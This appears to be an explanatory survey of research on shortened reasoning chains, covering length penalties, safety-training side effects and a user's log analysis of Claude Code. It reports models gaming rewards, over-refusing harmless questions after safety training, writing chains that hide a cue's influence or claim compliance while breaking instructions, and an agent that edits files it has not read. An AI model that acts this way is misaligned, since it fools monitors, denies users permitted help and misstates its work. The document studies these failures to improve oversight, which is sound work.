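The cosine reward varies with an answer's length along a cosine curve. The reward from Kimi k1.5, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, compares each answer's length with the shortest and longest in its group. Trained with the cosine reward, Llama wrote about nine tokens per problem, enough for little more than a final answer, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by almost two thirds.

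Wang, Li and colleagues describe such a model as having fallen back on rote memorisation. Their example comes from a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which answers the inequality x²/(x − 3)² ≥ 0 with only the correct interval. This cannot establish memorisation, because a square divided by a square is never negative. The model only has to exclude x = 3, and it might do that without writing any steps. The drop in Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 39.3% to 33.7% is better evidence of damage.

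The reward combines accuracy and length, so it can rise while accuracy falls. With the plain penalty from the first example and γ = 0.0001, a model that answers 60% of problems correctly in 6,000 tokens earns 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on average. If its accuracy drops to 40% but it uses only 1,000 tokens, it earns 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is 50% more.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues saw this happen with another method that rewards answers for being shorter than others in their group. Accuracy on the training problems at first fell while the total reward rose. After training, MATH-500 accuracy had fallen from 84% to between 74% and 78%, while accuracy on the much harder AIME problems went from 29% to between 25% and 30%. Accuracy again fell more on the easier benchmark, as expected if brevity dominates the training signal once most answers are right.

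### Collapse without a length penalty

A model's outputs can collapse even when the reward doesn't depend on length. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, Le, Do and colleagues (2025) trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on grade-school mathematics. They rewarded correct answers, use of a required format and answers that contained an integer. Some responses shrank to about 10 tokens. The model had learned to write little more than digits, which sharply raised its integer reward but made its answers less accurate.

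The integer reward was meant to help because a model this small rarely answers correctly at first, so a reward for correctness alone gives it almost nothing to learn from. Partial rewards for format give the model more to learn from, but they are easier to earn than the correctness reward. When Le and colleagues added a reward based on length in the same setting, the responses grew to the 200-token limit instead, again without any improvement in correctness.

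The collapse probably did not affect every run. Final accuracy averaged 27.5% over three runs without the length reward, close to the original 27.8%, but with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Le and colleagues avoided the problem by adding rewards for responses that resembled earlier successes and differed from earlier failures.

As in the earlier experiments on learned skipping, the shortening required neither a length penalty nor safety training.

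### A reward that discourages checking

Wang, Li and colleagues propose scoring conciseness with a 3-billion-parameter model that rates each solution, instead of counting tokens directly. The rating adds to the reward only if the answer is correct. When the researchers added the rating regardless of whether the answer was correct, the trained model's correctness score on validation problems fell by 9.8%.

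Qwen2.5-7B trained with the conciseness score used 20% fewer tokens than when trained with a reward for correctness alone, and its average accuracy rose from 39.3% to 42.5%. Most of that gain comes from two small benchmarks. One has 40 problems, so its increase from 42.5% to 55% is five more correct answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 and on a large set of olympiad problems fell by about two points each.

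The researchers used a large model to rate the example solutions from which the small one learned, and instructed it to give low scores to solutions with "additional confirmation or verification". A model trained on this reward learns not to check correct answers. If its chains later contain no self-checks, the cause is the developer's definition of conciseness, and neither an overloaded prompt nor a lack of ability is needed to explain their absence.

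### Telling the patterns apart during training

The results above suggest what a developer would see in each case.

| Pattern | Token count | Total reward | Accuracy on separate test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy shortening | Falls, then levels off | Rises | Holds or rises |
| Length collapse | Falls, sometimes to the bare answer | Rises | Falls |
| Training collapse | Falls | Falls | Falls |

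Healthy shortening and length collapse produce similar plots of token count and total reward, so a developer who plots only those two can miss the collapse. Plotting each part of the reward separately helps. In Le and colleagues' run, the integer reward and the correctness reward diverged as the responses shrank.

Average accuracy can also be misleading, because different methods fail on different problems. Hard cutoffs hurt accuracy most on AIME, where many correct solutions exceed the limit, while plain length penalties hurt it most on grade-school problems. Under the plain penalty, DeepScaleR lost 3.6 points on hard problems and 9.7 on easy ones, so a developer who tested only hard problems would have missed the larger loss.

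Repeated attempts are another way to check for collapse, because a model that has collapsed onto one kind of short answer gains little from trying again. Peng and colleagues counted the problems that a model solved at least once in up to 16 attempts. Their trained model stayed ahead of the original at every number of attempts, which suggests that it could still find varied solutions.

### Testing whether a short chain hides an influence

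A short chain can lead to the right answer and still omit information an overseer needs. Researchers often study this with a hint test, in which they ask a model the same question with and without a cue, such as a sentence claiming that most doctors choose option D. If the cue changes the answer, a second model, the monitor, reads the chain and has to determine whether the cue influenced the answer.

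*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) scores the monitor with a measure from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025). The measure multiplies an adjusted detection rate by the geometric mean of two rates at which the monitor correctly raises no alarm, one with the cue present and one without it.

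The adjustment is necessary because a model sometimes gives the suggested answer even without the cue. Suppose it chooses D 40% of the time with the cue and 10% without it. The cue then explains about three quarters of the D answers given with the cue. If the monitor flags 60% of these D answers, its adjusted detection rate is 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. If it also raises no alarm in 90% of the other cases, with or without the cue, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 out of a possible 1.

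Earlier studies of length penalties disagreed. As Lewis-Lim and colleagues recount, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that such penalties would make chains of thought harder to monitor, and confirmed this on toy tasks by penalising chains above a fixed length. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from a penalty on the number of words, though some models learned to exploit their reward while reasoning in Chinese. Chinese may have helped them avoid the penalty, because it has no spaces between words and a simple word counter would count very few.

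Each of those studies tested a single penalty. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models with three methods on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. One method cuts answers off at a fixed length. Another, called L1, states a target length in the prompt and penalises deviations from it. The third rewards correct answers for being shorter than others in the same group. They tested L1 at three target lengths, which makes 15 trained settings.

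One set of cues concerned the user's views. For example, a model might have to judge a policy on clean-energy tax credits while another message revealed the user's political leanings. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, although some chains were 70% shorter. Even the shortest chains usually began by describing the user and related the answer to their views.

The other cues were misleading remarks in medical questions, and with these, heavy compression did matter. Most models lost 0.1 or less, but all three lost more than 0.2 with L1's shortest target, 512 tokens. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

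In one question, a teenager develops muscle rigidity and a high temperature after surgery. The correct treatment is dantrolene, but the prompt includes a cue that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. Both the original Qwen3-8B and its compressed version answered cyproheptadine. The original gave the cue as its reason, while the compressed version gave clinical reasons for choosing the drug.

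Compressed chains often hid the cue's influence. Some no longer mentioned the cue, and the monitor classified Qwen3-8B as having ignored it in 40% of responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. Others mentioned the cue only as support for a conclusion the model seemed to have reached by itself, and the share of these rose from 11% to 37% in Qwen3-4B. A search for the cue's wording would count them as open acknowledgements, although a reader would not learn from them that the cue had decided the answer.

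The loss correlated with how much training had shortened the chain relative to the original model's (a rank correlation of 0.68 across the settings), but absolute length did not predict it. The most compressed Olmo 3 model wrote longer chains than a mildly compressed Qwen3-8B but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for the Qwen model.

### When the model becomes less predictable

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested faithfulness by measuring how much a chain helps another model predict what the model that produced it will do on a similar case. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the chain and 80% with it, the chain has closed a third of the gap to 100%, so the score is 33%. This score fell in 11 of the 15 settings. In Olmo 3, L1 shortened chains by about 70% and lowered the score from 38.4% to about 21%.

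The main reason was that the trained models answered the same question less consistently, not that text was missing. No explanation can make an inconsistent model fully predictable. Across the settings, changes in the score correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (rank correlation of 0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

When asked to predict diabetes from patient records, the original Olmo 3 said yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and in its reasoning chains it named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with L1 at a middle target length, it still named glucose but said yes for about a quarter of patients with normal levels, so its explanation no longer matched its behaviour.

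Compression does not always have this effect. The group-based method shortened Qwen3-8B's chains by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%. So a drop in faithfulness after training does not by itself show that steps are missing. A researcher should first ask the model the same questions several times to check whether its answers have become less stable.

### Recovering information lost to compression

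Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that compressing a model's reasoning makes it less monitorable, and they describe a way to reverse part of that loss. They trained gpt-oss-120b with a length penalty for 200 steps and had a judge model rate its chains of thought from 0 to 4. The rating combines legibility with coverage, which is whether the chain contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output.

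They then trained the compressed model to write more informative chains. They rewarded each chain for making its own answer more probable than the other chains written for the same question did on average. A chain that fits every answer equally well gets no reward. The training concentrated on the least informative chains and limited how far the model could change the answer it gives after a given chain. Without that limit, the model could have raised its reward by giving old wording a new, private meaning.

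| Benchmark | Original rating | After compression | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Much of the lost information can evidently be expressed in few tokens. But the losses were modest, so recovering 23.6% of the loss on AIME was a gain of only about 0.06 points. Recovery was best on GPQA, which also supplied the training questions.

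These ratings are compatible with Lewis-Lim and colleagues' milder results because the two measure different things. A chain that leaves out two lines of algebra loses coverage even if no cue influenced the answer. A chain can also admit in one sentence that it followed the user's opinion while omitting most of the other reasoning. Compression should therefore hinder a monitor who needs the whole argument more than one looking for a single admission.

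### When training rewards the hidden behaviour

Hint tests may make compressed chains look safer than they are. As Yan and Hewitt (2026) point out in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a cue in the prompt often turns up in the chain, so a monitor can succeed just by matching the two. This doesn't work for a habit the model acquired in training, because the prompt contains no cue to match.

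They tested this by rewarding models for doing the opposite of their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only responses over the limit earned a reward. By the end of training, all three models exceeded the limit every time, sometimes writing three times as much as it allowed. Their chains of thought were still mostly about how to stay within it. Across three such tasks, the monitor flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the faulty reward, and the average score on the measure used in the hint tests was 0.13.

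The training used no length penalty, and the reward depended only on the output. Rewarding the wrong behaviour was enough to make the models' actions differ from the reasoning in their chains. By contrast, the mathematics training in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiments never rewarded following a user's opinion or a misleading medical remark, so hiding it would not have increased the models' reward.

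Neither of these studies tests the most worrying combination, a length penalty together with a reward for behaviour the prompt forbids. Training matched models on Yan and Hewitt's tasks, with and without a length penalty, would show whether the penalty makes such behaviour even harder to detect.

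## Experiments that add safety training

The training runs above shortened reasoning through rewards for correct answers, format or brevity. Safety training also changes the model's parameters, so it could change how the model reasons about harmless problems. The Olmo 3 checkpoints could not isolate this effect. Most of the experiments below add safety training to a finished reasoning model and measure what changes.

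### The "Safety Tax" experiment

The effect is named after *Safety Tax*, a March 2025 paper by Huang, Hu and colleagues. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from an ordinary Qwen model, and fine-tuned it for five epochs (passes through the examples) on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses.

They did this separately with two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every reasoning chain is the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The other dataset was 1,000 harmful requests sampled from SafeChain (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Its reasoning chains discuss each request at length before refusing.

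The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks and the harmful score, which is the percentage of 1,000 harmful test questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen parent | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
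| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but halved average accuracy. The resulting model did worse on every benchmark than its Qwen parent, which never had the reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered average accuracy by about 7 points and halved the harmful score. Huang and colleagues concluded that a model can't be made safer without losing some reasoning ability.

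They then repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. Each cell gives GPQA accuracy followed by the harmful score.

| Model | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 / 60.4 | 35.35 / 0.8 | 51.52 / 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.56 / 50.7 | 40.40 / 6.3 | 54.55 / 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.49 / 29.5 | 34.85 / 1.2 | 41.41 / 30.5 |

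The DeepSeek model lost only 1.01 points with SafeChain, about two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues suggest that the text was familiar to the model because another distilled DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses. LIMO-32B lost 8 points with SafeChain, and its harmful score rose slightly. It did not become safer on this measure, so greater safety cannot explain its loss.

### What the comparison leaves open

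The main results report accuracy but not chain length. After DirectRefusal training, the model may have answered mathematics problems with one-sentence chains, or it may have written long chains with more errors. The paper's sample chains don't show which happened, because they respond to harmful or offensive requests.

The two datasets differ in more than length. SafeChain's text comes from a reasoning model and varies with the request. DirectRefusal combines refusals from an older dataset with one fixed sentence, which appeared 5,000 times in s1.1-32B's training over the five epochs. The larger loss could come from the short chains, the repetition or the unfamiliar text.

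Most importantly, the experiment did not include a version of the model trained on equally short harmless data. Such data might pair easy questions with the fixed chain "I can answer this question at once!" and a brief answer. If training on it reduced accuracy just as much, the refusals would not be needed to explain the loss. Without that control, the experiment shows that this fine-tuning damaged reasoning, but not that the safety content was responsible.

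### Chain length on harmless problems

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports some of the missing measurements, giving the average number of tokens that Qwen3 models wrote on science and mathematics problems before and after several kinds of safety training. One uses STAR-1, a dataset of about 1,000 examples whose reasoning chains are based on written safety policies. SafePath is another existing method, and SafR and SafB are the paper's own.

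| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 7,554 | 14,895 |
| After STAR-1 | 3,449 (−54%) | 12,338 (−17%) |
| After SafePath | 4,869 (−36%) | 11,817 (−21%) |
| After SafeChain | 5,105 (−32%) | 12,533 (−16%) |
| After SafR | 5,213 (−31%) | 14,473 (−3%) |
| After SafB | 6,540 (−13%) | 14,882 (0%) |

The larger models showed a similar pattern, although the problems have nothing to do with refusal. STAR-1 cut Qwen3-14B's output by 51% on the science questions and 24% on AIME. SafePath cut Qwen3-32B's by 24% and 19%.

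According to the paper, models trained with its own methods use about as many tokens as the original model. That holds for AIME, but SafR shortened Qwen3-8B's answers to the science questions almost as much as SafeChain did, while SafB lengthened Qwen3-32B's answers to the same questions by 25%. Safety training therefore does not always shorten output, even on the same benchmark.

This is the most direct evidence that brevity can spread from safety training to harmless problems, but it lacks the same control. STAR-1 might shorten chains because its examples are shorter than the model's usual reasoning, whatever their subject. The token counts also don't show which part of the output shrank or whether the missing text was useful.

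Safety training could favour brevity on harmful requests for another reason. Jiang and colleagues found that unsafe responses tend to be longer than safe ones, since a refusal takes fewer words than instructions. When they forced DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model to leave its chain empty, the share of safe responses on one benchmark rose from 36.4% to 99.7%. Forcing the model to reason for longer raised the share only to 42.2%. A training method that rewards only safe responses might therefore reinforce short chains on harmful requests.

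### The same requests with different responses

Contrary to Huang and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues had reported that SafeChain preserved performance in mathematics and programming. They trained two distilled DeepSeek models on all 40,000 of its examples. For comparison, they also trained the same two models on the same requests with responses from GPT-3.5, an older model without long reasoning chains. The last column gives the share of safe responses to a set of harmful requests.

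| Model | Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 83.4% | 40.0% | 39.3% | 36.4% |
| 7B | SafeChain | 83.6% | 33.3% | 39.6% | 53.4% |
| 7B | GPT-3.5 responses | 79.4% | 33.3% | 14.5% | 95.2% |
| 8B | None | 86.6% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 46.6% |
| 8B | SafeChain | 83.2% | 43.3% | 40.5% | 62.3% |
| 8B | GPT-3.5 responses | 70.0% | 16.7% | 17.4% | 98.1% |

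Training on the GPT-3.5 responses cut accuracy by more than half on LiveCodeBench, a set of difficult programming problems, although the requests were the same as in SafeChain. Requests about harmful subjects are therefore not enough to cause the loss. The responses matter, but the two sets differ in author, length and how firmly they refuse, so the comparison does not show which of these differences is responsible. The models trained on GPT-3.5 responses also became much safer, so the comparison does not rule out a trade-off between safety and accuracy.

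Despite the damage elsewhere, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 39.0% to 62.2% on HumanEval, a set of simpler programming tasks, after training on GPT-3.5 responses. This would make sense if the training mainly hurt performance on problems that need long reasoning, though it may also have taught the model to format its code more reliably.

Several differences in training could explain why the two groups disagree about SafeChain. More than half of the requests in the full dataset are harmless, while Huang and colleagues used only harmful ones. Jiang and colleagues made two passes through the data, compared with five by Huang and colleagues. Their learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters, was a fifth as large. Both of Jiang and colleagues' models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the SafeChain text should have been relatively familiar to them.

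"Preserved" also overstates some of the results. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.4 points on MATH-500, while its AIME score rose from 5 to 13 correct answers out of 30. Safety examples are unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics. The test used only one attempt at each of 30 problems, so the change probably reflects mostly noise.

### Short safety reasoning without a large loss

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, varied the length of the safety reasoning more systematically. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The responses to the harmful requests took one of several forms:

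- Long: chains from DeepSeek-R1, written under instructions to refuse firmly and without wavering.
- Short: brief reasoning from GPT-4o about whether the request is harmful.
- Template: a check of the request against eight fixed categories of harm.
- Empty: no reasoning, followed by the same one-sentence refusal each time.

Each cell in the table gives average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, followed by the average success rate of three kinds of harmful prompt. A lower success rate is better.

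| Model | Before | Long | Short | Template | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.4 / 63.3 | 58.9 / 6.7 | 59.7 / 7.3 | 57.4 / 4.0 | 58.4 / 63.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.2 / 60.0 | 41.9 / 6.0 | 42.8 / 6.0 | 45.3 / 7.3 | 44.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 / 60.0 | 76.6 / 6.7 | 77.0 / 12.7 | 79.0 / 2.7 | 66.8 / 1.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.5 / 52.0 | 73.4 / 3.3 | 75.3 / 1.3 | 74.8 / 2.7 | 54.4 / 26.7 |

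In all four models, accuracy was slightly higher after training with short safety reasoning than with long safety reasoning. In the 32-billion-parameter model, short reasoning almost eliminated harmful responses, and accuracy rose by about two points. So neither safety content nor brief safety reasoning necessarily causes a large loss of accuracy.

Empty chains were riskier and lowered the accuracy of the two larger models by 13 and 19 points. The smallest model lost nothing, apparently because it learned nothing from them. The losses were concentrated in particular subjects. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on programming but hardly changed on mathematics. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500 but improved slightly on programming. This may be because each model began to leave its chain empty on one kind of problem and kept reasoning on the other.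 Token counts for each benchmark would test this, but the main results include only accuracy.

DirectRefusal falls between the template and the empty chain, since it contains text but no reasoning about the request. Training on it greatly reduced reasoning performance in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but their training settings may also have contributed. In tests on only their 7-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues found that high learning rates markedly reduced reasoning performance. Their best rate was a tenth of the one Huang and colleagues used, though the best rate for a larger model could differ.

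### Rewriting safety data in the model's own words

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (February 2026), Xie, Huang and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar text causes the loss. The paper shares an author, Tiansheng Huang, with *Safety Tax*. They had the target model rewrite each safety chain and refusal in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten text. If a rewrite was too long or only commented on the instructions, they kept the original in the data.

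The experiments used three safety datasets and s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the first experiment. R1-ACT, the only dataset not yet described, contains reasoning chains with a fixed structure that covers what the request means, whether it is harmful and how to respond. Before safety training, s1.1-7B had an average accuracy of 57.8% on four benchmarks and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful requests.

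| Dataset | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten text | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy but lowered safety by three points. Learning to refuse therefore did not cause most of the original loss. After training on the rewritten text, the model's solutions to math problems were also closer to the original model's.

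Xie and colleagues attribute the recovery to the more familiar text, but a reasoning model that rewrites "I should not answer this question!" 1,000 times is also likely to produce varied and often longer chains. The results for STAR-1 suggest that these changes matter, since its chains already contained varied reasoning and rewriting them recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost. To isolate the effect of familiarity, the rewritten chains would have to match the originals in length and variety.

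The scores may not be fully reliable. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model got 19.2% on MATH-500 and 57.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while s1.1-7B got 81.4% and 28.7%. This reversal suggests that the scoring program missed some correct answers or that the 5,000-token limit cut off some responses. Scores may also vary considerably between training runs. Two runs that both seem to have used 600 original DirectRefusal examples scored 16.4% and 29.0%.

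The strongest evidence that safety training doesn't have to reduce accuracy comes from a side experiment by Xie and colleagues. They used QLoRA, which keeps the model's original parameters fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. With rewritten DirectRefusal data, safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.7% and average accuracy from 57.8% to 59.2%. With the original data, the same method left the safety scores exactly the same, so the comparison cannot show how much the rewriting contributed. The experiment does show that this model could become much safer without losing accuracy on these benchmarks.

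Other work also shows that the size of the loss in reasoning performance depends on how the developer carries out the safety training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model into generating its own safety reasoning, trains it on the result and reports a favourable balance between safety and reasoning. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), one existing method consistently lowered reasoning performance, while the paper's own method mostly preserved it.

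### Safety training by reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and acknowledged that their findings might not extend to reinforcement learning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, compare both. They also define the safety tax formally:

safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after)

The tax is the drop in the model's reasoning score, its average performance on harmless problems, after safety training. If the score falls from 65.5 to 61.5, the tax is 4, and if it rises, the tax is zero. The definition ignores length, so a model that halves its reasoning chains without losing accuracy has a tax of zero. It also attributes the whole drop to safety training without testing whether safety training caused it. Fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as recipes, could produce a tax by the same formula.

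The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks for three distilled DeepSeek models. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms, and the reward here depends only on whether the response is safe. GRPO is the group-based method used to train R1-Zero.

| Model | Before | STAR-1 | PPO | GRPO | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9% | 43.5% | 44.1% | 44.2% | 47.4% |
| 7B | 65.5% | 61.5% | 62.1% | 61.8% | 64.8% |
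| 14B | 73.4% | 68.7% | 72.2% | 72.5% | 73.8% |

Rewarding only safety lowered scores by about 1 to 4 points, far less than DirectRefusal did in the earlier experiments. We would expect this if unfamiliar text causes much of the damage, because reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it wrote itself.

SAVeR² trains on safety and reasoning problems together and tries to prevent one from undoing the other. At each step, it calculates two gradients, lists of numbers that show how to change the parameters for each goal. If the two point in conflicting directions, it removes the part of the safety gradient that would harm reasoning:

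corrected safety gradient = s − [min(0, s · r) / (r · r)] × r

Here s is the safety gradient, r is the reasoning gradient and the dot is their inner product, which is negative when the two gradients conflict. Suppose a model has two parameters, with r = (1, 0) and s = (−0.6, 0.8). The inner product is −0.6, so the correction adds 0.6 × (1, 0) to s, which gives (0, 0.8). The corrected update no longer works against reasoning but keeps the rest of the safety signal. This protection is only approximate, and the loss in reasoning that may remain grows with the square of the learning rate.

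By Sun and colleagues' definition, a tax of 0.7 points remains for the 7-billion-parameter model, although they say the method effectively eliminates it. That model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Removing the gradient correction lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on MATH-500 and by 1.2 points, or about two problems, on LiveCodeBench. These small differences are limited evidence that conflicting gradients cause the loss of accuracy. The comparisons use only accuracy, so they also don't show whether the method preserves chain length.

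Part of the SAVeR² reward depends on the chain of thought, which should assess whether the request is safe and contain nothing malicious. More generally, grading the chain can teach a model to leave an objectionable consideration out of its chain while still acting on it.

### Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones

Spillover from safety training is easiest to see on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers use sets of these questions to measure over-refusal, the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests. Sun and colleagues found that a distilled DeepSeek model refused 4.7% of these questions on average before safety training and 35% after training with STAR-1. After training with SafeChain, it refused only 2%, but it was much less safe than after STAR-1.

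Xie and colleagues looked at what their models wrote on XSTest, one of these collections. The original s1.1-7B refused none of the harmless questions, while the version trained on DirectRefusal refused about half. The models relied heavily on wording from the safety data, including "I should not answer this question". This shared wording is much stronger evidence of a link between the short chains and the safety examples than a lower token count would be.

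Xie and colleagues suggest that repeated safety templates also explain why the trained models' solutions to MATH-500 problems share so few words with the original model's. If so, some chains on mathematics problems would be short refusals. But the observation they cite comes from XSTest, so confirming their explanation would require counting the templates in the mathematics solutions.

Harmless examples in the training data can limit this spread. When Zhang and colleagues left out their 100 harmless requests, over-refusal was as high as 54.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model. With those requests included, it was between 6.7% and 12%. Reasoning accuracy stayed close to the original in both cases. The harmless training requests and the test questions both came from XSTest, though they didn't overlap, so the benefit could be smaller on requests less similar to the training examples.

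When trained without the harmless requests, the model refused far too often but could still solve mathematics and programming problems. Over-refusal is therefore weak evidence that safety training has damaged a model's reasoning in general.

Training could also teach a model to leave its chain empty on a particular subject. Zhang and colleagues' empty-chain data paired harmful requests with no reasoning and a fixed refusal, and a developer could do the same with politically sensitive questions. If DeepSeek-R1 left its chain empty when asked about one country's politics but reasoned at length about the same question for another country, overload or a general length penalty would be an unlikely cause. Training on that subject would be a better explanation, provided that the researcher ran the model directly and no product filter had replaced its output. Even then, the researcher could not tell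 from the empty chain whether the developer had trained the model to avoid the subject or the model had learned to do so from examples written by another model.

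## Reports from deployed products

People who use a reasoning model through a commercial product can record how it behaves over months of real work, though they cannot retrain it and often can't see its settings or its full reasoning. One user kept such a record of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which a Claude model reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. From February to April 2026, many users complained that the tool had begun to take shortcuts.

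### The user analysis

In early April, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub posted an analysis of Claude Code logs and complained that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the account to Stella Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, wrote that the analysis "appears to be" hers. Ben Vanik's GitHub account has a full copy, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), with a note that Claude produced it from his data. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, started a discussion on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, and a user called noxa linked to Vanik's files there and claimed to be the author.

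Most likely, Laurenzo filed the complaint, Vanik supplied the logs and directed the analysis, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text. The blog post *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) also credits Laurenzo with the complaint and Vanik with the data analysis. The arithmetic needs checking because the model under suspicion wrote up the evidence.

The logs cover 6,852 sessions from 30 January to 1 April. They contain 234,760 tool calls, in which the model reads a file, edits one or runs a command, and 17,871 thinking blocks, which are separate stretches of reasoning. Only 7,146 of these blocks include readable text, because Claude Code gradually stopped storing it between 5 and 12 March.

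Commentators mostly quoted these figures correctly. An exception is *Thinking Depth Regression*, which attributes to the model a 642% increase in the word "simplest" that occurred in the user's prompts. The model's use of the word rose from 2.7 to 4.7 times per 1,000 tool calls.

### Estimating reasoning that users cannot read

Each thinking block has a signature, an encrypted string that stays in the log even when the reasoning text is missing. In the 7,146 readable blocks, signature length correlated closely with text length (r = 0.971), so Vanik's analysis used signatures to estimate the length of the hidden text. Its figures imply about 2.65 signature characters per character of text. At that ratio, a signature of 1,464 characters corresponds to about 553 characters of reasoning.

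| Period | Estimated median length of a thinking block | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 characters | |
| Late February | 720 characters | −67% |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 characters | −75% |
| From 12 March | 600 characters | −73% |

Even the readable text was probably a summary, since Anthropic does not return the raw chain of thought. The estimates therefore describe the length of summaries, and a change in how Anthropic writes summaries or signatures could change the estimates. Hiding the text can't have caused most of the fall, though, because that happened while the text was still readable.

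The starting figure of 2,200 characters is less reliable because it covers ten days and the analysis doesn't report the number of blocks. For the whole period from 30 January to 7 March, the medians were 553 characters during working hours and 607 in the evening and at night, so the long early blocks were probably a small part of the sample.

Median reasoning length also depends on the mix of work. Suppose each planning block contains 2,200 characters of reasoning and each routine edit block contains 500. If planning drops from 60% of blocks to 20%, the median falls from 2,200 to 500, even though the model plans and edits as before.

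The analysis also claims that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to demand, but its hourly figures are not evidence of this. After the text disappeared, the ratio between the longest and shortest hourly medians rose from 2.6 to 8.8. But the longest median came from only 13 blocks, written around 1 a.m. Without that hour and another with only 50 blocks, the ratio is 2.6 again.

### Changes in the agent's behaviour

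An agent can skip steps in its actions as well as in its reasoning. For example, it can change a file without reading it first, and the log shows this even when the reasoning is hidden.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
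| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Visible self-corrections, such as "oh wait" in the model's output, became more common after the thinking blocks became shorter, so the model may have moved some of its checking into the text that users see. Heddaya and colleagues saw a similar shift when they cut off reasoning after a fixed number of tokens.

These measures also depend on the kind of work being done. The number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the last week of January to 6.3 in the first week of February, before any of the product changes that Anthropic later described. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler project. In early March, he expanded to five to ten or more sessions at a time, across ten projects. In March, 26% of requests came from subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts for tasks such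 as research and code review. The expansion came too late to explain the changes in February, but it could explain some of those in March.

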